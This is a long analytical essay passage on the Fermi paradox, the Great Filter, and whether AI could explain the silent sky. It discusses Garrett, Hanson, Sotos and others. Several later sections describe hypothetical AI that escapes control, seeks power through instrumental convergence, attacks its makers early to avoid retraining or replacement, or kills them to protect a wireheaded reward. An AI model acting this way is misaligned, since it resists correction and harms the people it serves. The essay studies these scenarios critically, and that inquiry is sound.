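Mills and colleagues argue that environmental conditions often delayed evolution. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago. Humans therefore could not have lived here for the first 91 per cent of Earth's history, however fast evolution worked. This gives geologists a ready explanation for a long delay in our arrival, which Carter had found hard to imagine.

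Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and weakening the evidence that a step was hard doesn't show that it was easy. If the first complex cells prevented all later attempts, we have one success and can't tell how long the next would have taken. Mills and colleagues also acknowledge that the rise of oxygen may have needed an unusual planet. That would still be an early filter, but a geological one instead of a biological one. If oxygen-rich planets and intelligent life both arise easily, however, the early filter is weaker and Hanson's argument becomes more alarming.

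Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the hard steps but adds the waiting. After an innovation, the planet may need hundreds of millions of years to change before the next one is possible. If a planet stays habitable for a time H and these delays add up to D, the last of n hard steps comes on average at

(n × H + D) / (n + 1)

Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable life, which Watson puts at 5.7 billion years. That timing fits four hard steps with no delays, or two or three, including the emergence of humans, with 1.5 billion years of delay. For the others, Watson favours oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells. Animals are a weaker candidate, because complex multicellular life evolved several times.

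Estimates of the number of hard steps therefore range from zero to nine or more, even though they draw on much the same history. Even three steps, each with odds of about one in twenty million, could account for all of Hanson's twenty-two factors of ten, but we can't tell from their timing whether the odds were that low.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson and his co-authors applied the hard-steps model to the whole universe. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and keeps that space until another grabby civilisation takes it. No other grabby civilisation can begin inside its territory. The model has three parameters: the speed of expansion, the rate at which grabby civilisations appear, and an exponent that reflects the number of hard steps.

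Their main argument is that humanity seems to have arrived very early. About 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, and some last roughly two thousand times as long. By the formula above, a planet with ten times as long to complete six hard steps is a million times as likely to do so. So if planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life, most of it should appear in the far future. Hanson and colleagues find that if planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is among the earliest one per cent of advanced life to appear under nearly all their assumptions. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, six hard steps put us in roughly the earliest tenth.

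"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" argues that humanity seems to have appeared early because "grabby" civilisations, which expand rapidly, will soon have taken all the available space. Any civilisation that finds the universe empty has to arise before then, and compared with others that do, we are not especially early.

The model implies that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. On this model, we see none because they expand at more than half the speed of light, so their light reaches a place only shortly before they do. Civilisations that started close enough for us to see would mostly have arrived here by now. In blog posts collected as *Our Future*, Hanson adds that any we could see would probably look enormous, so larger telescopes are unlikely to find small ones. Each civilisation would eventually control between 100,000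 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants might meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

The argument depends on several unproven assumptions. Planets of small stars may be unsuitable for advanced life because of flares, or because one side always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues answer that life on an ocean world might be unaffected, and that we shouldn't assume advanced life must follow Earth's path. If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, most of the puzzle about why we appeared so early disappears, though Watson's two or three hard steps would still make us early if planets of small stars can host advanced life. The argument also assumes that we would see an expanding civilisation, but *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without leaving marks we could detect from afar.

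If the model is roughly right, the filter is also smaller. Hanson puts grabby civilisations at about one per million galaxies, and the 2021 paper counts about 100 million stars in an average galaxy. That makes one expansion for every 10¹⁴ stars, so the filter is fourteen factors of ten instead of twenty-two. It is smaller because we see distant stars as they were billions of years ago, when few civilisations had had time to evolve, which makes most of the 10²² stars in view weaker evidence than a simple count suggests.

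For the late filter, the important quantity is R, the number of ordinary civilisations for each one that becomes grabby. A civilisation like ours then has one chance in R of expanding. Hanson and colleagues calculate how large R must be before we should expect even one other ordinary civilisation:

- active somewhere we could in principle see it: more than a thousand
- at any time in our Galaxy's past: more than ten thousand
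- active in our Galaxy now: more than ten million

The first and last figures assume that such a civilisation lasts a million years. Anyone who expects SETI to succeed soon should therefore be pessimistic about humanity's chances of expanding. But R might be small. When one of the authors asked Twitter users about humanity's prospects, the median answer implied an R of about 2.5. At that value, there have probably never been other civilisations in the Galaxy.

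Suppose that AI stops 999,999 civilisations in every million. R is then a million, and perhaps a hundred civilisations have arisen and ended in the Galaxy before us, with probably none active today. We would see the same empty sky as with an R of 2.5. Under the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers, we would favour larger values of R, but we can't choose between them from the model alone.

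### Mars and planets of other stars

Finding a second origin of life would tell us more about the filter than another calculation would. In September 2025 NASA announced that a rock on Mars called Cheyava Falls contained a potential biosignature, a feature that living things may have produced. Space Daily's *In September 2025, NASA announced that a Perseverance sample* (2026) stresses that this was not a detection of life. The Perseverance rover had drilled into mudstone in an ancient river channel and found organic carbon beside tiny mineral "leopard spots". Space Daily's *In an ancient Martian river channel, Perseverance drilled into a mudstone* (2026) explains that microbes on Earth can leave such patterns when they consume organic matter, but that chemistry without life may also produce them.

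The evidence for carbon grew stronger in June 2026. Thompson (2026), in *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules*, reported that rover data had confirmed large carbon-based molecules in the Bright Angel formation, where Cheyava Falls lies. Gohd (2026), in *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*, reported that measurements of two mudstones produced hundreds of detections, the most robust yet in Jezero crater. But Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, wrote that either life or ordinary chemistry could have made the compounds, and that only samples returned to Earth could settle the matter.

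Even a confirmed discovery of microbes beyond Earth would change estimates of where the filter lies much only if they had arisen independently of life on Earth. Suppose you had put a 50 per cent chance on the origin of life being the main improbable step, 30 per cent on a later biological step, and 20 per cent on something still ahead of us. A confirmed independent origin would all but rule out the first possibility. If nothing else changed, the other two would rise to about 60 and 40 per cent, so the chance that the main filter lies ahead would double but remain lower than the chance that it was a later biological step.

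The effect on the calculation by Sandberg and colleagues would be larger. If life arises on every suitable planet and their other ranges stay the same, the median rises from 0.32 to about 3,000 detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, and the paradox returns. That probably overstates the change. Their range for the probability that life leads to intelligence never goes below one in a thousand, partly because their curve for the origin of life also covers later changes in genetic machinery. A fossil microbe would tell us little about those changes, or about complex cells. Watson already thinks that life may begin easily, and such a discovery would not change the two steps he favours as the hard ones.

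Astronomers could test those later steps by observing the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Watson, writing in August 2025, expected such observations to start providing answers over the next few decades. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, astronomers may find worlds resembling the early Earth, with microbes but no oxygen-rich air, and will almost certainly find none resembling the Earth of the last two billion years. Mills and colleagues predict that both kinds will be common, with the older planets richer in oxygen. Detecting oxygen alone wouldn't settle the question, because sunlight and chemistry can sometimes produce it without life. Oxygen together with methane would be much stronger evidence of life, since the two gases destroy each other and something has to keep replacing them.

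Finding many such planets but no technosignatures would be worse news than finding fossils on Mars. It would suggest that one of the two steps Watson favours is easy, which would leave complex cells, intelligence or a filter in our future to explain the silence.

### How much is left for technology

On present evidence, the late filter could be anything from a negligible part of the total filter to most of it. Radio searches hardly narrow the range. In the grabby model, if technology stopped all but one civilisation in 10¹², 100,000 might be active in the Galaxy today. That is one for every million stars, so a survey of a thousand stars would almost certainly miss them all.

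Our uncertainty about biology is large enough that biology alone could explain the whole filter, without any contribution from technology. Anyone who attributes ten of the fourteen factors of ten, or twenty of the twenty-two, to AI needs a reason based on AI itself. The silence can't rule out a much smaller effect either. If AI destroyed nine in ten civilisations, astronomers couldn't distinguish that from a slightly wrong estimate of how often complex cells evolve.

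## The argument that AI ends civilisations before they spread

The best-known case for the cosmic claim comes from the astronomer Michael Garrett, of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Manchester. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that civilisations build superintelligence before they can live anywhere but their home planet, and do not survive it. His argument runs as follows:

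1. Every technical civilisation develops AI, and then superintelligence, early in its technical history.
2. Superintelligence arrives before the civilisation has self-sufficient settlements on other planets.
3. A civilisation on a single planet does not survive it.
4. So technical civilisations last only 100 to 200 years, and very few exist at any one time.

He takes it for granted that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way, and offers the rest as a hypothesis.

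### A race between AI and space travel

Garrett is most concerned with the gap between AI and space technology. AI advances through computation and data, and AI systems can help improve their successors. Energy and materials limit spaceflight, and settlers would also have to cope with the medical effects of living in space and govern a society spread over several planets. Garrett thought superintelligence might arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement could take many decades or centuries.

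On Earth, superintelligence seems likely to arrive before a self-sustaining space industry. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* estimates that in roughly 50 to 200 years, machines could maintain and extend an industry in space without supplies from Earth. That estimate is a guess, but few people expect superintelligence to take longer.

Garrett describes two ways AI might end a civilisation. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival powers might put it in charge of weapons, and its speed could turn a minor conflict into a nuclear war that nobody intended. Later, a superintelligence might see living creatures as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and release an engineered virus. He doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, since a superintelligence would gain little from a slow, fragile body.

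The war would destroy the machines too, but the virus would leave the superintelligence alive. Garrett says a superintelligence would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy, where we ought to be able to see it. In an article for The Conversation, he describes the downfall of both the biological and the AI civilisation. This avoids the problem but requires every superintelligence to perish along with its makers.

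The paper's second point is that regulation lags behind AI. Governments disagree about what they want from AI, some would bend any rules they signed, and researchers are scattered across the world. Garrett concludes that regulation will be "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve". His argument depends on this difficulty more than his emphasis on space suggests, because being slow to settle other planets is fatal only if a civilisation also fails to control its AI.

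### One or two civilisations, or a hundred million

To connect these short lifetimes with the silent sky, Garrett uses the Drake equation. He takes the combined value of its three astronomical terms from Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*. Prantzos reckons that about eight stars a year have formed in the Galaxy on average, that a tenth of them have a suitable mass, and that a fifth of those have a planet of roughly the right size and orbit. This comes to about 0.1 habitable planets a year. For the chance that such a planet goes on to produce life, intelligence and technology, Garrett also uses 0.1, which he calls highly optimistic. That gives

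N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

With L between 100 and 200 years, the Galaxy has one or two civilisations at any time, and ours is one of them.

Garrett says this is consistent with the failure of radio searches, but so are many other combinations. Prantzos points out that the biological factor is "not constrained from below", meaning we have no evidence for a minimum. If it is one in a billion, N is only 0.0001 even if civilisations last a million years. Prantzos reads a value below one as a fraction of time, so the Galaxy would contain a civilisation for one year in every ten thousand, which would explain the failed searches without AI.

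Garrett's own values lead to a bigger problem. A rate of 0.01 civilisations a year is one per century, or about 100 million over the ten billion years of the Galaxy's history. Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, write the relation as

N = N(total) × L / (age of the Galaxy)

Shortening L reduces the number of civilisations alive now, but not the number that have ever lived. If AI stopped 99.9 per cent of those 100 million from spreading, 100,000 would still have been free to do so, and by the usual estimates any one of them could have crossed the Galaxy within a few million years. Sandberg and colleagues raise the same objection to self-destruction in general, arguing that a mechanism that stopped only 99 per cent of civilisations would do little to resolve the paradox.

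The table keeps Garrett's 0.1 habitable planets a year and changes only the biological factor.

| Chance that a habitable planet produces a technical civilisation | Civilisations ever | Alive now if L is 150 years | Alive now if L is a million years | Share AI can let through if only one is to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 million | 1.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 0.015 | 100 | 1 in a million |
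| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.000015 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | almost 0 | 0.0001 | no filter needed |

The figure of 100 million could be too high or far too low. If civilisations usually take about four billion years to evolve, as ours did, only planets that formed in the Galaxy's first six billion years have had time to produce one, which reduces the figure to about 60 million. Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, leave L out of the Drake equation because they want to know how many technological species have ever existed. They count 60 billion planets in the habitable zones of the Galaxy's stars, including the small, dim stars that Prantzos excludes. Applying Garrett's one in ten to that count would give six billion civilisations for AI to stop.

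Another difficulty is that L is an average, which a few very long-lived civilisations can dominate. If 999 civilisations in every thousand last 150 years and the other lasts a billion years, the average is about a million years, and the Galaxy has 10,000 civilisations instead of one or two. Balbi and Ćirković simulated a million technosignatures within a thousand light years of Earth, with durations of up to a billion years and each order of magnitude equally likely. Nearly all those detectable today were very long-lived.

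That result depends on long-lived signatures being common. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that they are, since a transmitter that runs for longer uses more energy, so we should expect fewer long-lasting ones. But Garrett's figure would still not hold unless they were almost entirely absent. The energy argument also applies less well to a civilisation that collects new energy at each star it settles.

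We can't tell from Garrett's radio evidence whether L is closer to 150 years or 15,000. He notes that today's large telescopes cover such a small patch of sky that they would probably miss a handful of civilisations. They would probably miss 150 civilisations too. The absence of civilisations spanning whole galaxies, which he mentions more briefly, is much better evidence for a filter, but not for AI in particular.

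### How a small yearly risk adds up

It may seem absurd that one technology could stop 99,999,999 civilisations out of 100 million. The physician John Sotos has shown that the arithmetic is less absurd than it looks, at least for a danger that never goes away. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, supposes that E people or organisations are each able to end civilisation, and that each has a probability P of doing so in any given year. The chance that civilisation is still going after y years is

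C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

and the median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P).

His worked example has a million people able to release a civilisation-ending microbe, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of doing it in a given year. The combined risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and half of all civilisations have gone after 700 years. After 56,000 years, which is still very short by astronomical standards, only one in 10²⁴ remains. Applied to Garrett's 100 million civilisations, the same yearly risk gives:

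| Years at risk | Civilisations left |
|---|---|
| 200 | 82 million |
| 1,000 | 37 million |
| 10,000 | 4,500 |
| 18,400 | 1 |

To support his figure of a million, Sotos searched the medical database PubMed for papers on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015, and found more than 1.5 million authors, about 180,000 of whom had at least five papers. Most of them could not build a deadly virus, but he imagines a future in which hospitals routinely write custom viruses to treat cancer. If the world had as many hospitals per person as the European Union, its hospitals might employ a million people who do this every working day.

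Sotos also has a better argument than Garrett does that the danger is universal. Anything that evolves must pass on information to its offspring, and no copying process is perfect, so every evolved species will have something like genetic disease. A species that wants to live will look for cures, and anyone who can repair genes can also damage them. Sotos allows machine intelligences to count towards E, so an AI that could design and release a pathogen would raise the risk in his model.

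The argument's weak point is how long a civilisation takes to spread. Sotos treats settlements on different planets as separate civilisations, each with its own risk, so a civilisation is much safer once it has spread. If spreading takes 1,000 years, the table shows 37 million civilisations surviving long enough to do it. For only one in 100 million to survive the 200 years in Garrett's scenario, the annual risk would have to be about 9 per cent.

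The risk must also stay high. If it starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every century, 87 per cent of civilisations never succumb. Sotos expects that defence will not catch up so easily, because there may be a million ways to attack a living body, each needing its own remedy, and a vaccine is no use until people have made and distributed it. This is a reasonable worry about the next few centuries, but it is much harder to believe that defence would lag behind in every civilisation for tens of thousands of years.

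Differences between civilisations weaken the filter. Sotos argues that if P varies, survival will be lower than his formula predicts. He is right about variation among people within one civilisation, because a single person determined to end it is enough. But if some civilisations are safer than others, the average survival rate rises. Suppose the yearly risk is 9 per cent almost everywhere, but one civilisation in a thousand is careful enough to cut it to 0.09 per cent. About 83,000 of these careful civilisations will survive 200 years. They make up almost all the survivors, so the typical risk has little effect on the total.

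### What a short lifetime would prove

If we could show from the sky alone that civilisations die young, Garrett would at least have half of his case. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, try to find the longest lifetime that the silence allows. They assume about a million Earth-like planets in the Galaxy, each habitable for five billion years, and suppose that every one of them produces a technical civilisation once. If civilisations last L years, the number alive at any moment is

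N = 1,000,000 × L / 5,000,000,000

For N to be no more than one, L can't exceed 5,000 years.

Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is an upper bound under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction. They consider anything from 100,000 to ten million planets plausible, and that range alone moves the bound from 50,000 years down to 500. If only one suitable planet in a million produces a civilisation, the bound rises to five billion years, which is as long as the planet itself stays habitable and therefore uninformative.

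Rahvar and Rouhani acknowledge that, even on their assumptions, N could be greater than one, because several civilisations could exist at once and never find each other if they lasted less than about 100,000 years. They believe that decades of radio searches make longer lifetimes hard to accept, since a signal sent from anywhere in the Galaxy in the past 100,000 years could be reaching us now. But we have searched little of the radio spectrum, and Gray's figures suggest that we could easily have missed such a signal. Rahvar and Rouhani's calculation also doesn't identify what ends civilisations, and they list AI as a danger alongside asteroids, pandemics, climate change and war.

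Garrett has since shown that his figure of 100 to 200 years need not mean that civilisations die out. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) puts the same range into the same equation and again gets one or two civilisations, but the years now measure how long a civilisation remains detectable. In this scenario, AI speeds up a civilisation's technology so much that it soon stops using anything we know how to look for, and it may then flourish unseen for an immensely long time. He calls this a "transcendence filter".

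He works out the length of the detectable period, τ, as

τ = ln(K(max) / K(min)) / α

K(min) and K(max) are the lowest and highest levels of technology that our instruments can detect, and α is the rate at which technology grows. If the detectable range covers a millionfold improvement, and technology doubles every five years, τ is about 100 years. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) puts τ below about 20 years for machine civilisations that double their technology in less than a year. The millionfold range is an assumption, but changing it has little effect on τ because the formula uses the range's logarithm.

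The same number can therefore apply to civilisations that AI has killed and to civilisations that AI has made enormously successful. Both possibilities fit the radio silence, but neither explains why no successful civilisation has come here or built anything large enough for us to notice.

### Would every civilisation go the same way?

The argument therefore depends on how universal the failure is. Even if each of the three premises is true of 99 per cent of civilisations, about 3 per cent will escape at one step or another, assuming the exceptions are independent. Out of 100 million civilisations, that is about three million.

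Garrett mostly extrapolates from Earth to other civilisations. In The Conversation, he estimates that civilisations might last less than a hundred years, basing this on the rough time between 1960, when humans could first exchange signals across interstellar distances, and 2040, when he expects superintelligence. His paper also calls it "probable" that all technical civilisations will badly misjudge the effects of AI. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that the word "probable" is "so soaked in our own outlook" and doubts that we can model what an alien would value.

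The usual justification for reasoning from Earth is the Copernican principle, that we should not assume our situation is special. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) explains that, under this principle, we should expect evolution on Earth to reflect the Galactic average for planets of its age. If we are typical and AI is about to destroy us, it probably destroys most civilisations. But to explain the silence, it must also destroy the most cautious one in 100 million, and we can learn almost nothing about that one from a typical example.

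Mark Bailey, who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, relies on the same principle in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023), a paper for intelligence analysts. He arrives at AI largely by ruling out other threats. He cites an estimate that the chance of natural causes wiping out humanity in any given year is below one in 14,000, and probably below one in 87,000. He argues that climate change is slow enough for people to respond, and that nuclear weapons are hard to make and people have lived with them for decades. That leaves technologies that spread easily and that people don't understand, and he considers AI a good candidate.

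The argument by elimination fails to rule out the most important alternative explanations. A low rate of natural extinction suggests that natural causes seldom wipe out species like ours, but it doesn't show how often such species evolve. Bailey dismisses the idea that life rarely begins because it would make Earth special, but this overlooks Bostrom's point that observers always find themselves on a planet where life arose.

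Bailey's stronger argument is that very different AIs may all end up competing with their makers, because surviving, acquiring resources and improving their abilities would help them achieve almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. It is the best reason to expect similar trouble on different planets, because it doesn't depend on human psychology. He compares the result to the arrival of modern humans among the Neanderthals.

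He combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. But if goals can vary that freely, some of the AIs built by 100 million civilisations should want their makers to flourish. A shared tendency among AIs to seek power could make such successes rare, but they would be rarer than one in 100 million only if nearly every attempt to choose an AI's goals or limit its power failed.

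Bailey also raises the possibility that a single hostile AI escaped from its makers long ago and now travels through the Galaxy, destroying any biological civilisation that reveals itself. One civilisation's failure to control its AI could then explain the loss of all the others. He admits that this sounds like science fiction, and the AI would have to remain remarkably inconspicuous.

AI could also keep civilisations at home without harming them. According to "Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter", Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations will leave their most complex decisions to AI, which will see no rational case for an expansion driven by prestige or romance. The paper replies that what is rational depends on what you want. Sending out a few small probes as a backup makes sense whenever

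p × V > c

where p is the chance of a disaster at home, V is the value of what would otherwise be lost, and c is the cost of the probes. For an advanced civilisation c is tiny. Popov's filter therefore needs nearly every civilisation to place almost no value on a backup, or to believe that it faces almost no danger.

Some of the pressures in Garrett's argument probably apply everywhere. Any technological species would find it useful to automate thinking. Copying software is quicker than building a habitat, and lifting a ship off a planet takes a lot of energy whoever builds it. Natural selection also tends to produce creatures that compete, so the temptation to adopt a powerful technology before a rival does is probably not unique to humans.

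Other parts of the argument may apply only to Earth. Our first electronic computers and our first large rockets appeared in the same decade, but there is no obvious reason they had to. A species on a smaller planet could reach orbit more easily, and one with a second habitable world nearby would have a much stronger reason to go into space. A species with one government might develop AI slowly because it had no foreign rival to fear. The humanlike motives that Amodei sees in current models come from human writing, and another species might build its AI in a completely different way. If only one civilisation in a million had the right combination of these advantages, there would still be a hundred exceptions.

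In a later paper, "Blink and you'll miss it", Garrett expects rates of technological growth to differ widely across the Galaxy, depending on biology, culture and the design of AI systems. Some societies, he says, may deliberately limit development or suspend a technology because it is unsafe. Any of these could prevent the sequence of events in his 2024 paper, in which AI always arrives too soon for anyone to control it or escape.

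The arguments for universality also work for other dangers, which is a reason to doubt them. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that intelligent species invent contraception and medicine, have too few children and gradually die out. He sees no reason why this should not happen to extraterrestrials. Sotos argues much the same about biotechnology, and Garrett about AI. All three treat a trend from a few decades or centuries on one planet as a law for the whole Galaxy. These trends could be dangerous to us even if none of them is universal.

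Garrett recommends strict international regulation of AI and faster progress towards living on other planets, but this advice is hard to reconcile with a filter this strong. If either remedy works even once in a thousand attempts, AI can't be what silenced 100 million civilisations, unless hardly any of them tried. That would be odd, since any civilisation with a telescope could notice the lack of signals from others and worry about it. If the remedies almost never work, we need some reason to think our attempt will go better than theirs did.

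## Whether a hostile AI would leave the sky silent

An expanding AI, meaning one that outlives or replaces its makers and spreads through space using matter and energy, would give astronomers on other planets as much to see as if its makers had spread instead. Such an AI can't explain the Great Silence, however many civilisations it has destroyed. Anyone who thinks AI is the Great Filter therefore has to explain why nobody sees the machines either.

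### The coloniser that takes over

Two writers made this objection in 2010. In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Katja Grace considered an AI that rapidly gains power, escapes human control and rearranges the reachable universe to suit its goals. If that happened here, our star would have passed the whole Great Filter, because dead matter would have turned into something that expands. We would also be the first civilisation in roughly our past light cone to get that far, since an earlier AI would already have rearranged our surroundings. So if such an AI is coming, the entire filter must be behind us.

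In *Beware future filters* (2010), Hanson argued that if even a tenth of the filter, measured in orders of magnitude, is still to come, humanity has less than a one per cent chance of starting a visible expansion. He wanted people to take the prospect of a future disaster seriously, but added in brackets that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

Gregory Lewis built on that remark in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, an essay he had posted on the forum LessWrong by late 2012. If the filter lies ahead of civilisations like ours and consists mostly of hostile AI, then many civilisations must have built hostile AIs, and we should either see those AIs spreading or not be here at all. Lewis concluded that the more confident we are in a late filter, the less we should expect an expanding AI to kill us. Expecting such an AI to kill us is likewise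 a reason to place more of the filter in the past.

He also thought the silence was substantial evidence that AI makes up a smaller share of the total existential risk. This is less secure, as he partly admits. Suppose intelligent life arises on only one planet in a googol (10¹⁰⁰), and only one civilisation in ten survives building AI. The sky would be silent, and we would still have a 90 per cent chance of dying. We can't rule this combination out, because biology alone could account for the whole filter, so the objection does little to weaken the local claim.

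The people most worried about AI readily accepted the objection. In the comments on the LessWrong version, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that hostile AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle. He described this as the standard view at the Singularity Institute, the AI safety organisation he had co-founded. Another commenter worried that if the filter were late but were not AI, something else in our future would have to be much more likely than AI to stop us. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected, and certainly hoped, that some hidden factor makes civilisations rare to begin with.

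In *Don't fear the Filter*, Alexander (2014) focused on how few exceptions a filter can allow. By that standard, hostile AI seemed to him a better candidate in theory than global warming or nuclear war, but he found it hard to believe that almost every advanced civilisation would fall to it.

The later post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that, unless we are unique, something must limit a civilisation's growth within the next five to seven factors of ten. The limit might be self-destruction, but it can't be an AI that consumes resources without end, because we would see the results. This is reassuring only if other civilisations got as far as we have. If none did, the empty sky is not evidence about how AI turns out.

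### How surprising the silence would be

Suppose that n civilisations reached our stage early enough, and near enough, for us to notice any expansion that followed. Let q be the chance that any one of them gave rise to an expansion, whether by living settlers, obedient machines or hostile ones. If their fates were independent, the chance that all of them stayed silent is

(1 − q)ⁿ

With ten civilisations and an even chance for each, this is about 0.001.

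| Earlier civilisations (n) | Chance of silence if q = 0.5 | Chance of silence if q = 0.01 | Largest q that leaves an even chance of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻³⁰² | 0.00004 | 0.0007 |
| 1 million | practically zero | practically zero | 0.0000007 |

To see what hostile AI does to these figures, split q into two parts. Let a be the chance that AI destroys or replaces its makers, e the chance that makers who keep control go on to expand, and m the chance that an AI which has got rid of its makers does so. Then

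q = (1 − a) × e + a × m

If machines are as likely to expand as their makers, m equals e and the risk from AI drops out of the equation, so the sky would look the same whether that risk were one per cent or 99 per cent.

If hostile AIs are more likely to expand than the civilisations that built them, dangerous AI makes the silence harder to explain, which is what Yudkowsky meant. Suppose that one civilisation in ten would expand if left alone, but nine hostile AIs in ten would. If AI poses no danger, ten civilisations have about a 35 per cent chance of all staying silent. If AI replaces its makers nine times out of ten, the chance that a civilisation or its AI expands, q, rises from 0.1 to 0.82, and the chance that all ten stay silent falls to about four in a hundred million.

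The cosmic claim therefore needs a to be very close to one and m to be very close to zero, but the usual argument for a high a is also an argument against a low m. If instrumental convergence leads very different AIs to turn on their makers for resources, it should also lead them into space, where most of the energy and matter is. The claim needs a special explanation for why an AI would kill for resources and then ignore a hundred billion stars.

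### Machines that die with their makers

The simplest explanation for the silence is that the machines don't last. AI might help somebody design a plague or start a war before machines can run an economy by themselves. Once the people were dead, nobody would mend the power lines or make new chips, and the computers would fail within years or decades. A careless or malicious person with access to a capable AI could cause this even if the AI weren't hostile. Astronomers elsewhere would see nothing, as with any other disaster confined to one planet.

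I find this the most believable of the silent scenarios for a single civilisation. Its weakness is that it has to happen in the limited period between when AI can help to kill everyone and when machines can keep themselves going. For only one civilisation in a million to survive that period, the risk of extinction would have to be about 24 per cent a year if the period lasts 50 years, or about 50 per cent a year if it lasts 20.

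The period could well be short. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, by Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, lists what machines would need to do to have their own industry in space: plan over long periods, build and repair things, process local materials, make at least some critical components, keep computers running for centuries and launch probes to other stars. His estimate of 50 to 200 years applies to the whole list. To outlive its makers, an AI would at first need only to keep some existing factories, mines and power stations on Earth working.

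An AI that wanted to survive would also have good reason to wait until it no longer needed people. But it might attack early if it expected its developers to retrain it soon or a rival system to overtake it. Waiting would then mean losing its goals for certain, so even a small chance of success might look better. A rushed attack could wreck the infrastructure that it and people both depend on.

However, mutual destruction requires the two sides to be fairly evenly matched. If the AI is too weak, its makers switch it off and are more careful next time. If it is strong enough to win easily, it takes over a working civilisation. Even if each AI had only a small chance of being able to expand, a silent sky would be unlikely if there were many of them. If a thousand civilisations each suffered a rushed takeover, and each attempt had a one-in-twenty chance of leaving an AI that could expand, the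 chance that none did would be about 5 × 10⁻²³.

### Machines that stay at home

In other scenarios, the machines survive their makers, or at least remain in working order, but have no reason to travel. Dougan thinks they will never have reasons of their own. He forecasts that if fertility settles at about 1.35 children per woman, the world's population will fall to roughly ten million by 2500 and below 10,000 by about 3000. He expects machines to take over more and more of the work, but only as tools, and to stop operating when the last human dies. He expects the same to happen to other intelligent species.

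Dougan then argues that machines probably do not become conscious, because conscious machines would colonise the universe and nobody sees machines doing so. This doesn't follow, since there may have been no earlier civilisations to build any. Machines also wouldn't have to be conscious to colonise the universe. A virus spreads without consciousness, and a self-copying probe needs only the ability to follow its instructions.

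Even if Dougan is right that machines remain tools, people can use them to expand into space. He forecasts about four centuries of shrinking population and improving machines before humanity falls to ten million. Someone might well launch a probe in that time, if only because they could see the end coming. One self-copying probe would be enough, even if its makers were dead when it arrived.

An AI might instead have goals that are easy to satisfy. A commenter on Lewis's essay gave the example of wireheading, in which a system finds a way to trigger its own reward signal and pursues nothing else. Such an AI might kill its makers to stop them from interfering, then stay near one star. But it would still need energy and protection from accidents, and a modest store of spare parts elsewhere would make its reward safer. To stay there, it would have to value resources or safety enough to kill a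 civilisation, but value its own future too little to make a backup.

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov has a gentler explanation for the silence, in which AI need not harm anybody but has no rational reason to expand into space for prestige or romance. He may well be right about missions meant to plant flags or send heroic crews.

Backups are a different matter, because they serve a practical purpose and cost very little. Ivliev considers a ten-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is

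½ × 10 kg × (3 × 10⁶ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

or 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much as a large power station produces in half a day. Ivliev counts some 10,000 possible targets within a hundred light years. One probe for each would carry less than a thousandth of the energy humanity now uses in a year. Engines waste energy, and a probe that can build things on arrival may have to be much heavier, but the bill would have to rise enormously before it troubled a civilisation with an industry in space.

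Popov's idea explains the silence only if nearly all rational minds end up indifferent to such backups. Many of the arguments that AI could be hostile rely on the orthogonality thesis, which implies that they wouldn't. Anyone who accepts Popov's explanation for every civilisation has to reject that thesis, and with it part of the usual reason for fearing AI.

A stranger possibility is an AI that keeps its planet quiet on purpose. Suppose somebody tells a powerful system to protect the natural world above all else. The system might decide that industry is the threat and attack power grids, factories and supply chains until little industry is left. It would not build a space industry of its own, since it would see that as a threat too. The attack would not have to succeed completely. Any survivors would find a second industrial revolution harder than the first, because the most accessible coal,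 oil and ores would already be gone.

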